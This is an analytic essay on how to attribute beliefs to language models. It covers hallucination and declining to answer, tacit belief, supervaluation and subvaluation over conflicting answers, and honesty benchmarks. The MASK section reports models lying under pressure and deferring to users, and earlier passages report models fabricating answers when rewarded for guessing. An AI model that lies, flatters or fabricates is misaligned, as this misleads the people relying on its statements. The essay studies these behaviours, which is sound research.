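How often a model says "I don't know" depends heavily on its training, which makes the answer harder to interpret than it looks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They imagine a Model A that admits uncertainty whenever it is unsure and never makes anything up, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever A would admit uncertainty. Model B gets the higher score, so developers who train models to do well on these tests encourage guessing.

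Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. A recorded answer can therefore reflect no belief. Part of the problem arises in the first stage of training, before any training on tests. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished this stage to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

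The scoring rule also affects how much an "I don't know" reveals. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its credence in its best answer is above r. On a yes/no question with r = 0.75, it should say yes if its credence in the claim is above 0.75, no if it is below 0.25, and "I don't know" in between. An "I don't know" is then compatible with a credence of 0.7, which many people would count as believing the claim. If r is below 0.5, the model should always answer a yes/no question, because its credence in one of the two answers is at least 0.5.

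Real training only approximates this calculation, but the reward does change how often models decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between answering more questions correctly and making fewer things up. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. On its own, that rule makes declining the safest reply to every question, but the trained model, Qwen3-8B, still answered many. It rarely declined before training, and afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of often obscure facts about people and things, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

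The model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But it now attempted only 44.8% of them, so it got about 18% of all the questions right, compared with roughly 22% before. If the training didn't change its answers to the questions it still attempted, it would have got fewer than one in ten of the declined questions right. So after this training, "I don't know" was good evidence that the model didn't know the answer. Before the training, the absence of "I don't know" was very weak evidence that it did.

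A missing answer can mean different things in models with different training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people, and more models answered "unknown" when the person was less well known. But some models declined often, while others always wrote a confident biography. A researcher should check how often a model usually declines before drawing any conclusion from its missing answer.

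In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. They found a group of internal features that are active by default and push the model towards saying it can't answer. When the model recognizes a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these default features and it answers. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, so the default features stayed active and it declined. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

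On this account, "I don't know" is closer to "I don't recognize this name" than to "I have no belief about this question". A model may recognize a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked about. Recognition then switches off the default answer, "I don't know", and the model makes something up.

A later paper, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), complicates this account. It found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but the direction pushed the output towards fabrication rather than refusal. When the researchers asked for the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, a late layer of the network gave about 99% probability to "Nor" as the next token, because the model was copying the name. The model had the information that Norlandia was invented but did not use it as a believer would, so the case fails half of the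 representationalist's test for belief.

### Suspended judgment

A person who suspends judgment has usually considered a question and concluded that the evidence doesn't settle it, whereas someone who is ignorant may have no evidence at all. Both might give a probability of 0.5 that a particular bridge opened before 1900, but they should respond differently to new evidence. If a photograph of the finished bridge turns up with "1895" on the back, the ignorant person should raise their probability a lot. Someone who has already weighed five records on each side should raise it much less. A researcher can test a model for this difference by asking it for a probability, adding one piece of evidence, and seeing how far the probability moves.

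A model can also suspend judgment as a matter of policy. Developers often train chatbots to stay neutral on contested political questions, so a neutral answer doesn't show that the model has no leaning. The philosopher Paul Silva holds that someone can suspend a belief while continuing to hold it. A judge who thinks the defendant is guilty, for example, might set that opinion aside until both sides have spoken. So the researcher should also look at tasks that don't call for neutrality. If a model declines to say when the bridge opened but always puts it in the right place on a timeline of 1880s engineering, it may well believe that the bridge opened before 1900.

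### Questions nobody asked

Most missing answers in any record are missing because nobody asked the model the question. Schwitzgebel, in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), imagines Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree if anyone asked, and she would be surprised to learn otherwise. But it is implausible that she has stored each of these beliefs separately, which is a problem for representationalists.

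Several representationalists noticed this problem, among them William Lycan in his 1986 essay "Tacit Belief". The usual solution is to separate core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from the stored ones. If Cynthia has stored the claim that there are four bottles of beer in the refrigerator, she tacitly believes that there are fewer than five.

Counting everything a person can quickly derive as a belief includes too much, though. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but before doing the sum, most people don't yet believe it; they are only disposed to. Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) distinguishes having a stored belief, as a sleeping person does, from being ready to form one when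 the question comes up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, speed is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates what someone tacitly believes from what they could merely derive.

Suppose nobody has asked a model whether Canberra is in the southern hemisphere. If the model would immediately say yes however the question was worded, and would recommend summer clothes for a January trip there, then it already believed this. Now suppose the unasked question is whether 7,387 is divisible by 83. The model might get this right after writing out the division (83 × 89 = 7,387) but do no better than chance when it has to reply with a single word. In that case, it was disposed to form the belief but didn't have it until it did the division.

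Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could realistically test which of a person's beliefs are core and which tacit. Response times, for instance, also depend on how long the person takes to process the sentence. Audi's distinction is easier to test in a language model, because a researcher can forbid written reasoning, then allow it, and compare the answers. The researcher can also copy a conversation and ask the question many times, only in the copy. This shows what the model would have said and leaves the original conversation unchanged. A correct one-word answer still doesn't prove that the model already held the belief, since the network may have done some calculation before producing the word.

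The Open Encyclopedia describes a tacit belief as one that a person would have agreed with if someone had raised it. By itself, this standard is too generous for language models, because the answer a model would have given must also be stable to count as a belief. DeepSeek-V3 would have given a birthday for Kalai whenever anyone asked, but not the same one each time, so it had no belief about the date before being asked.

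Some stable patterns of behavior do not come from any stored claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a chess program that almost always brings its queen out early, although the program contains neither that instruction nor anything that quickly implies it. A coding agent might likewise check the same folder first in every project without storing a claim that it should. A dispositionalist can compare this habit with how someone who held the belief would behave, without asking whether the belief is stored. A representationalist who counts such habits as beliefs gives up much of what distinguishes the two views.

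### Unusable output and the cost of discarding it

An output that software can't parse may be a formatting slip, a refusal in unexpected words, or a sensible answer in the wrong place. It is weak evidence about what the model believes until someone reads it, and researchers often discard such outputs without doing so.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers to 16 prompts about each case, and kept a case only if all 16 outputs were readable. They started with 500 cases for each model in each subject. In the party game Werewolf, where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, this rule left 63.0% of the cases for Llama 3.1 70B, 81.4% for Gemma 3 4B and 100% for GPT-5.6 Terra. They also dropped about a fifth of Llama's cases in scientific forecasting, but only about 4% in kidney disease.

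One unreadable output is enough to remove a case. If failures were independent, about 97% of Llama's individual Werewolf outputs must have been readable, so most of the answers in the 185 discarded cases were probably readable too. The prompts also offered no "I don't know" option. The closest was the middle of a five-point scale, "Neither likely nor unlikely". If a model had responded to a yes/no decision by saying it couldn't tell, the software would have had no option to record and would have discarded the whole case.

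Discarding cases can bias a verdict. Suppose a model behaves coherently in 90% of the remaining cases (an invented figure). If it does so in only 60% of the discarded cases, which make up 37% of the total, the true rate is 0.63 × 90% + 0.37 × 60%, or about 79%. Without any information about the discarded cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 94%. A model with no discarded cases has no such range, so comparing 90% for Llama with 90% for GPT-5.6 Terra would not be fair.

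This problem probably doesn't overturn Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models behave more coherently. If Llama's discarded cases were its least coherent, including them would widen the gap. But the discarded cases might just have had especially long transcripts, in which case losing them may have made little difference. Smolin and Wilder's method can infer a degree of belief from only some of the outputs, so they could have kept the readable answers and checked whether these cases were less coherent.

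### Three ways to treat silence

The simplest treatment is to ignore silence and count only the answers. A researcher can also count it as an absence of belief, or fill in the missing answers in every consistent way and see which conclusions hold throughout. For the claim that the bridge opened before 1900, prompt 4 makes the following difference:

| Treatment | Prompts counted as yes | What it assumes |
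|---|---|---|
| Ignore silence | 2 of 3 | The model would have answered the silent prompts much as it answered the others |
| Count it as absence of belief | 2 of 4 | A model that believed the claim would have said so |
| Fill it in every consistent way | 2 of 4 or 3 of 4 | The missing answers would have been a definite yes or no, and consistent |

Ignoring a missing answer is reasonable when its cause has nothing to do with the claim, as when a server drops one request in fifty at random. It is a bad choice when the model says "I don't know", because if the model says this whenever it isn't confident, leaving those responses out makes it look confident about everything.

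Treating a missing answer as absence of belief works best for a model like the retrained Qwen3-8B, which usually did lack the answer when it said "I don't know." It fails for policy refusals, and it fails badly for questions nobody asked, since it would mean that Cynthia has no belief about whether there are fewer than 101 beers in her fridge. The researcher also has to keep absence of belief separate from disbelief, and so not record a missing answer as "no."

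A similar mistake is to count refusals as errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much a probe of the model's activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct, compared with using the prompt text alone. It first grouped refusals with wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of PopQA questions, and dropping these refusals reduced the improvement from 24.9 to 20.8. About a sixth of what looked like the model's knowledge of its own errors was therefore a signal that it was about to refuse. Dropping the refusals was right in this case because the question was about the answers the model attempted.

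Filling in the gaps is the most cautious of the three because it requires no theory of why the model didn't answer, but it often yields no definite conclusion. If the model gives no answer on either claim about the bridge, all four combinations of yes and no remain possible. The method is more informative when the model has answered a related question. For example, if the model has answered that the bridge opened in 1885, the only consistent answer to whether it opened before 1900 is yes.

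But logical consistency also settles questions that the model has never worked out. The only consistent answer to whether 7,387 is divisible by 83 is yes, so this treatment would credit the model with a belief it was only disposed to form. A researcher can avoid this by filling gaps only with obvious consequences, but must then decide how obvious a consequence has to be. The treatment also needs consistent answers to start from. Prompts 1, 2 and 3 already conflict, so no entry for prompt 4 can make the whole record consistent.

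## Supervaluation: counting as believed only what every admissible reading agrees on

Prompts 1, 2 and 3 in the bridge record describe three different bridges. A cautious researcher could attribute to the model only what all three descriptions share. Supervaluation is the rule that a claim counts as believed only if it is true on every admissible reading, meaning every consistent way of making the record precise.

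Logicians devised supervaluation for sentences that seem to be neither true nor false. No published work appears to apply it by name to the beliefs of a language model, so this section adapts it from the literature on logic. The closest work may be *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which concerns a data store whose branches can conflict, with revenue above a certain figure on one branch and below it on another. The paper calls its approach supervaluationism, but its formal appendix counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one branch, which is subvaluation.

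### Empty names and vague words

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, considered sentences such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Pegasus does not exist, and van Fraassen found no plausible reason to call the sentence true or to call it false. Yet "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" looks like a truth of logic.

His solution was to consider every way of arbitrarily giving the troublesome sentence a truth value. Each of these assignments, which he called classical valuations, keeps the truth values that the facts settle and works out compound sentences from their parts as usual. A supervaluation counts a sentence as true if every classical valuation makes it true, as false if every one makes it false, and as having no truth value otherwise. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is true on some valuations and false on others, so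 it has no truth value. "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" is true on all of them, so the supervaluation counts it as true.

Kit Fine used the same idea for vague words in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Suppose Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man. Some ways of making "bald" precise would count him as bald and others would not. Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. An admissible way cannot, for example, count Herbert as bald but not a man with fewer hairs.

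Fine's other example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" both lack a truth value, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no admissible way of drawing the line puts the blob on both sides of it. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. The parts of both conjunctions lack a truth value, but only the first conjunction is false, so no truth table can determine the status of a conjunction from the status of its parts.

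Likewise, a record may leave unsettled both whether the model believes the bridge opened before 1900 and whether it believes the bridge opened in 1900 or later. It should still be clear that the model doesn't believe both.

### The rule for a model's beliefs

Let A be a set of admissible readings with at least one member. Each reading assigns true or false to every claim under study and treats "and", "or" and "not" as classical logic does. For any claim:

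- the model believes it if it is true on every reading in A;
- the model disbelieves it if it is false on every reading in A;
- otherwise the claim is a gap, and the model neither believes nor disbelieves it.

A must contain at least one reading. If A were empty, no claim would fail on any reading in it, so the model would count as believing everything. A would be empty if a researcher required each reading to match every answer in the bridge record, because no bridge fits them all.

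The verdicts depend on which readings A contains. One option is to take a reading from each prompt. This stays close to what the model said, but it works only when the answers to a prompt are complete and consistent. The reply about manganese gave both iron and cobalt, so it supplies no reading.

Another option is to keep the answers in a partial record and fill the gaps in every consistent way. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (Vitali, 2026) describes conjecture similarly. Before a match, someone can keep all the known facts and work out what follows for the championship if team A wins, then what follows if it loses. Any conclusion that follows in both cases doesn't depend on the result.

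An interpretationist might prefer to count every equally good overall interpretation as a reading. Suppose a travel assistant never recommends a certain restaurant. On one interpretation, the assistant believes that the restaurant has closed. On another, it believes that the restaurant is open but serves bad food. If both explain its behavior equally well and no other interpretation does as well, then under the rule the assistant believes that the restaurant has closed or serves bad food, but has neither of the more specific beliefs. Finding the best interpretations is a separate problem.

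The choice matters for an objection to the whole approach. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, argue that if sentences without truth values raise a problem about meaning or classical logic, supervaluation doesn't solve it. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, describes the underlying worry, which is how anyone could learn about a vague language by studying precise versions of it. One could similarly ask how consistent readings could reveal the beliefs of a model whose answers conflict.

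Varzi replies that the objection loses its force if the vague language simply is a cluster of precise ones. A researcher who takes one reading from each prompt can reply similarly, because the readings are answers the model gave. Filling in missing answers is harder to defend this way, because some completions may contain answers the model would never give.

### The bridge record under the rule

Taking one reading from each of the first three prompts gives these results, where p is "the bridge opened before 1900" and q is "the bridge is built of iron":

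| Reading | p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | True | True | True | True |
| Prompt 2 | True | False | False | True |
| Prompt 3 | False | True | False | True |
| **Verdict** | Gap | Gap | Gap | Believed |

The model believes neither p nor q, but it does believe "p or q", which means it rules out a bridge that opened in 1900 or later and is not made of iron. A researcher can test this by asking, in a new chat, whether the bridge might be a steel one from the 1920s. If the model answers yes, the verdict was wrong, or at least depended on asking too few questions.

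Prompt 4 produced no answer to either claim. Filling in the missing answers in every consistent way gives four readings. Three repeat the readings from prompts 1, 2 and 3, but on the fourth p and q are both false, so "p or q" is false too. Adding that reading makes "p or q" a gap as well. All four combinations of true and false are now admissible, so the only claims about p and q that the model still believes are logical truths, such as "p or not p".

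One missing answer has therefore removed the only belief with any content. That is reasonable if the model didn't answer because it had never encountered the bridge and so had no basis for ruling anything out, but not if the answer is missing because of a formatting error.

### An unsettled claim or an unsettled word

Fine points out that the vagueness in "Casanova believes that he has had many mistresses" can come from the speaker's wording or from the belief itself. Casanova might have an exact number in mind, which the speaker describes as "many". Or his belief might be vague, and the sentence may report it precisely.

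"The model believes that the bridge opened before 1900" can also be unsettled either because the model's answers about the bridge disagree, or because they mostly agree but "believes" is too vague to settle whether that is enough. Supervaluation can handle both problems. The readings are ways the bridge might be in the first case and precise meanings of "believes" in the second.

Supervaluation can give opposite results on the same record, depending on what counts as a reading. Suppose a model says yes to p under 95 of 100 prompts and no under the other five. If each prompt supplies a reading, the readings disagree, so p is a gap and the model does not believe it. The readings could instead be precise meanings of "believes", each requiring a yes to at least a certain share of prompts. If any threshold from 70% to 90% is acceptable, the model passes them all, so it is true that the model believes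 p.

If the model says yes under only 80 of the prompts, p is still a gap when each prompt supplies a reading. But it is now indeterminate whether the model believes p, because 80% meets some of the acceptable thresholds and not others. If p is a gap, the model definitely lacks the belief, whereas if belief is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the model has it. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases are indeterminate in this sense.

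Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, gives a different reason to think that statements about belief can lack an ordinary truth value. The sentence "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction in classical logic, given plausible assumptions about truth, and some philosophers respond by giving up part of classical logic. Caie argues that anyone who does so should accept that statements about what a rational agent believes can also violate classical logic. The argument depends on special paradoxes and doesn't show that belief about a bridge is ever indeterminate, but it undermines the assumption that "the agent believes p" must be simply true or false.

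### What the rule keeps

Beliefs attributed by supervaluation never contradict each other, since no reading makes a claim both true and false. The model also believes everything that follows from its beliefs by classical logic, including the conjunction of any two of them. This is because all the believed claims are true on every reading, and each reading obeys classical logic, so their consequences are true on every reading too.

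A rule based on credence doesn't guarantee that someone who believes each of several claims also believes their conjunction. Suppose someone believes a claim whenever their credence in it is above 0.9, and has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten independent claims. Their credence that all ten are true should be 0.95^10, or about 0.6, so they believe each claim but not the conjunction.

The guarantee has a drawback, because a model does not work out everything that follows from what it believes. If every reading has to respect arithmetic, the rule attributes to the model beliefs it is only disposed to form, such as the belief that 7,387 is divisible by 83.

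Supervaluation also hides conflict in a model's answers. A model that firmly affirms p under half the prompts and firmly denies it under the other half has a gap at p. So does a model that has never heard of the bridge, once the researcher fills in its missing answers. But the first model will make confident false statements and the second may not, so a researcher should always report the record of answers along with the verdict.

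### Believing "p or q" but neither p nor q

Van Fraassen's rule makes "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" true without making either half true. Critics often insist, with emphasis, that if "p or q" is true, then EITHER p OR q must be true. Varzi mentions Jamie Tappenden's name for this complaint, the "objection from upper-case letters."

Fine answers with an ambiguous sentence, "John went to the bank". In his example John has gone fishing, so the sentence is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings, provided "bank" keeps the same meaning throughout, although neither half is true on both. The critic is right that on each meaning one of the halves must be true, but it need not be the same half on both meanings.

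The result is less strange for belief than for truth. Someone who has lost their keys may believe the keys are in the car or the kitchen without believing either that they are in the car or that they are in the kitchen. But that person has a view about the two places together, whereas the model was never asked about "p or q" in the bridge prompts. "P or q" was true on each reading for a different reason, and a representationalist might well find no single internal state that stands for it.

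Supervaluation can go badly wrong, as it does with DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday. If each of the model's three answers supplies an admissible reading, the model counts as believing that Kalai was born on one of those three dates. None of them is in the autumn, so it also counts as believing, wrongly, that his birthday isn't in the autumn. But a fourth attempt would probably have produced another date. A researcher who finds a belief of this kind should collect more answers and ask the model directly whether the disjunction is true.

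### Reasoning with "determinately"

Let "determinately p" be true on a reading if p is true on every admissible reading. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* defines a similar operator, under which a claim definitely holds if it holds however one fills in the subjective part of a situation. In the bridge record, "determinately p" means that the model's answers settle that the bridge opened before 1900.

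Adding this word interferes with some familiar patterns of reasoning. If p is true on every reading, then "determinately p" is too, so in that sense p entails "determinately p". Varzi describes four classical patterns that fail as a result:

- **Conditional proof.** If one claim entails another, it should be possible to infer the conditional "if the first, then the second". But "if p, then determinately p" is false on the reading from prompt 1, where p is true but the prompts don't all agree.
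- **Contraposition.** If p entails "determinately p", then "not determinately p" should entail "not p". It doesn't, since the bridge may have opened before 1900 even though the answers don't settle that it did.
- **Indirect proof.** "p, but not determinately p" can't be true on every reading, and assuming it leads to a contradiction. Its negation should then be true on every reading, but it is false on the reading from prompt 1.
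- **Proof by cases.** Both p and "not p" entail that the matter is determinate one way or the other. So "p or not p" should entail this as well. It doesn't, because "p or not p" is true on every reading of the bridge record, while p is a gap.

Proof by cases fails under supervaluation, which could easily mislead a researcher. The bridge either opened before 1900 or did not, but it doesn't follow that the model has settled on one answer or the other.

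These failures depend on what counts as a valid argument. On the most common definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on every reading whenever its premises are all true on every reading. Varzi calls this a global definition and prefers a local one, on which an argument is valid if, on each reading, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. All four patterns are valid on the local definition, but p no longer entails "determinately p". Rosanna Keefe, whose proposal Varzi discusses, keeps the global definition and weakens the patterns instead. For example, if p entails q, a reasoner may infer only "if determinately p, then q".

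None of this affects reasoning about the bridge itself, since ordinary logic still works for claims that don't contain "determinately" or a similar word. The danger comes from arguments that combine claims about the bridge with claims about what the model's answers settle.

### Which prompts are admissible

Supervaluation replaces a vague question about belief with a question about which readings to admit, and that question may be vague too. Fine calls this higher-order vagueness. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and James has slightly fewer hairs, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Varzi also accepts that "admissible" may be vague.

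Suppose a model affirms p under 40 plain English prompts but denies it under a prompt full of spelling mistakes. A real user might well write such a prompt, and a believer should cope with a few misspellings, but at some point the text becomes too garbled to count as the same question. The model counts as believing p only if the researcher excludes that prompt, and there may be no fact about whether excluding it is correct.

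One response is to apply supervaluation again and count p as believed only if it is believed on every reasonable choice of prompts. This is equivalent to admitting every prompt that anyone could reasonably include. Adding a reading can turn a belief into a gap but never the reverse, so the model is left with the same beliefs or fewer. A researcher who resolves every doubt this way may conclude that the model believes nothing except logical truths.

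It is better to choose prompts that suit the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a tutoring program believes the chemistry it teaches should use the kinds of questions students ask, including their spelling mistakes. The developer should choose these questions before seeing the answers, as with the choice of believer.

### One dissenting answer in a hundred

Unanimity is a severe test even when everyone agrees on the prompts. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question 99% of the time, and that its answers to different prompts are independent. The chance that all its answers agree with its usual one is 0.99^n, where n is the number of prompts:

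| Number of prompts | Chance of unanimity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | Under 1% |

A researcher who uses 10 prompts will probably conclude that the model believes the claim, while one who uses 100 will probably conclude that the same model doesn't. The model would need to give its usual answer about 99.95% of the time to have a 95% chance of answering all 100 prompts the same way.

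Real answers aren't fully independent. If the same few wordings cause most of the disagreements, unanimity is more likely than the table suggests. But adding a prompt can never make unanimity more likely. Ordinary estimates improve with more data, but under this rule a researcher who tests more prompts is less likely to find a belief.

Part of the problem is sampling noise, which a researcher can reduce by using the model's most probable answer to each prompt instead of a single random draw. A researcher can also relax the standard, for example by requiring agreement on only 95 of 100 prompts, but this gives up closure under conjunction. A model that denies p under five prompts and q under five others passes the test for each claim but affirms both under only 90 prompts.

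### No consistent belief, no lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of honesty, relies on something close to unanimity. It tests whether models lie under pressure, which requires knowing what each model believes. For each claim, the researchers compared what a model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally. MASK is the source of the White House prompt that Smith and colleagues criticized.

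Ren and colleagues asked the tested model the neutral question three times. For claims with a yes-or-no answer, they also gave it two prompts about related details. Another language model read each response and recorded the answer, if any. If the answers were inconsistent, or the tested model answered that it didn't know, they classed it as having "no belief" about the claim and did not count its later statements under pressure as lies.

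This resembles supervaluation in that one contradictory answer is enough to remove a belief. But the test checks each claim separately and ignores what else the answers have in common, so it would never find a belief like "p or q" in the bridge record. It also uses at most five neutral answers per claim, few enough that they can realistically all agree. With five answers, a model that gives its usual answer 99% of the time would pass about 95% of the time.

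The further prompts are not always neutral. One test claim is that a certain man committed voter fraud by requesting absentee ballots dishonestly. After the direct question, the researchers ask in a further prompt whether it isn't clear that the accusations are just political attacks. A model that agrees may lack a stable belief, or it may be deferring to the user. The classification also depends on the language model that reads the responses. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

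Responses that express no clear belief cause difficulty here too. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version of the test in an open-source collection, offers two ways of handling them. The "tolerant" setting ignores them in the further prompts, where only a direct contradiction counts against a belief. For the repeated direct question, it requires that more responses express a belief than don't. The "strict" setting assigns "no belief" if a response to any neutral prompt is unclear. Until March 2026, Inspect Evals treated unclear responses to the further prompts as contradictions, but the maintainers changed this to match the original code.

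The "no belief" category affects how honest a model appears. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, compared with 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was clearly honest in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question, refused, or had no consistent belief to contradict. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so the small model scores higher partly because it was rarely in a position to lie.

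Ren and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analysis without the "no belief" cases. Models trained with more computing power still lied more often, though the relationship was weaker. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which they take as evidence that language models have beliefs. A larger model might also pass because it has learned to answer consistently, but that would not explain why its answers about different details of the same fact are consistent.

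### Graded belief stability

A researcher can ask how many tests a belief survives, rather than whether it survives all of them. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad do this by comparing each belief with the model's other commitments. Their measure comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, not from supervaluation. On Leitgeb's theory, a belief must remain sufficiently probable when one supposes any other claim that the believer does not disbelieve. Like supervaluation, this theory requires something to hold in every case, but its cases are suppositions rather than readings.

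For example, a model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as a serious possibility. If the model supposes that Oslo is in Sweden, its probability for "Oslo is in Norway" should collapse. It has no such alternative for Paris, so its belief about Paris is more stable, even though the two beliefs look equally strong when considered separately.

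Dies and colleagues define the graded stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) is above t) / (total number of claims x).

Here x ranges over all the claims in the same subject, other than P, that the model doesn't disbelieve. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 45 out of 50 such claims, P's stability is 0.9. Under Leitgeb's original condition, P would be unstable whether it failed on 5 of the claims or on all 50.

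The researchers measured these probabilities with a probe that classifies a statement as true, false or neither from the model's activations. A model believes a statement if "true" is the most probable of the three, and suspends judgment if "neither" is. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that subject, so it can be well below one half. They estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P".

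They tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. They averaged the stability of each model's beliefs in each subject, and the median model scored 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. In the typical model, a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. This suggests that stability is partly distinct from confidence, though some of the remaining variation may come from how the probe measures stability.

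The scores are more useful for comparing beliefs than as absolute numbers. A different way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked beliefs similarly but gave scores closer to 1. The scores also depend on which other statements are in the test. Removing "Oslo is in Sweden" could make the belief about Norway look more stable without any change in the model.

Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts a model's behavior. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model about each, and challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The difference was usually small, with a median between 1 and 3 percentage points in each subject. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below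 it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The pattern is consistent enough to suggest that stability affects behavior, but the measure is not yet precise enough to predict whether a particular belief will survive a challenge. Survival is also not always a good sign, since a false belief that no evidence could change would be perfectly stable.

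## Subvaluation: counting as believed what at least one admissible reading supports

Supervaluation left the model with no belief about when the bridge opened, although the model answered that question in three chats. A more generous researcher could credit the model with everything it said. Under subvaluation, a claim counts as believed if it is true on at least one admissible reading, even if it is false on all the others.

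### From discussions to vague words

The logic behind this rule comes from the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who devised it for discussions in which each speaker is consistent but the speakers contradict one another. He presented it in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948). De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* quotes his suggestion that every statement in such a discussion carries an unspoken reservation, "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants in the discussion". An impartial arbiter who hears someone state p should therefore record only that p is possible. Jaśkowski was also thinking of science, because the physicists of his day explained different groups of phenomena with hypotheses that were not always consistent with one another.

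Cobreros (2013), in *Vagueness*, credits Dominic Hyde with first applying subvaluation to vague words, in 1997. If Tim is a borderline case of a thin man, competent speakers have no more reason to say "Tim is thin" than "Tim is not thin". Classical logic treats these sentences unequally because it makes exactly one of them true. Supervaluation treats them equally by making neither true, and subvaluation by making both true.

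*Inconsistency without Contradiction* (Varzi, 1997) borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis that is closer to a model's conflicting answers. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Dr Watson limps because of an old war wound in his leg. In others, the wound is in his shoulder and he does not limp. Under subvaluation, it is true in the world of Sherlock Holmes that Watson limps, and also true that he doesn't. But no story has him both limping and not limping, so it is false that he does both.

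### The mirror image of supervaluation

Subvaluation uses the same set of admissible readings as before. The model believes a claim if it is true on at least one reading and disbelieves it if it is false on at least one. A claim that is true on some readings and false on others is called a glut, and the model both believes and disbelieves it.

Each rule is the dual of the other, meaning that p is believed on one exactly when not-p fails to be believed on the other. The proof takes two lines:

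- The model believes p under subvaluation exactly when p is true on at least one reading.
- That happens exactly when not-p is not true on every reading, which is to say, when the model does not believe not-p under supervaluation.

Every gap under supervaluation is a glut under subvaluation, and vice versa, so a researcher who has all the verdicts from one rule can work out the other's. Both rules ignore how many readings support a claim, so a model that affirms p in 99 chats out of 100 gets the same verdict on p as one that affirms it in 50.

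### The bridge record under subvaluation

Prompts 1, 2 and 3 supply the readings, p is "the bridge opened before 1900", and q is "the bridge is built of iron":

| Claim | Prompts that make it true | Does the model believe it? | Does the model believe its negation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| q | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| p and q | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| p or q | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No |
| p and not-p | None | No | Yes |

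Under subvaluation, the model believes p, not-p, q and not-q, but never "p and not-p", which logic alone rules out. Among the other claims in the table, "p or q" is the only one the model believes without also believing its negation. Supervaluation singled out the same claim.

Under subvaluation, a model can believe two compatible claims without believing their conjunction. The model believes not-p because of prompt 3 and not-q because of prompt 2. But it does not believe "not-p and not-q", because no prompt produced an answer in which the bridge was both late and made of something other than iron. A conjunction is believed only if both halves are true on the same reading, and these two beliefs came from different readings.

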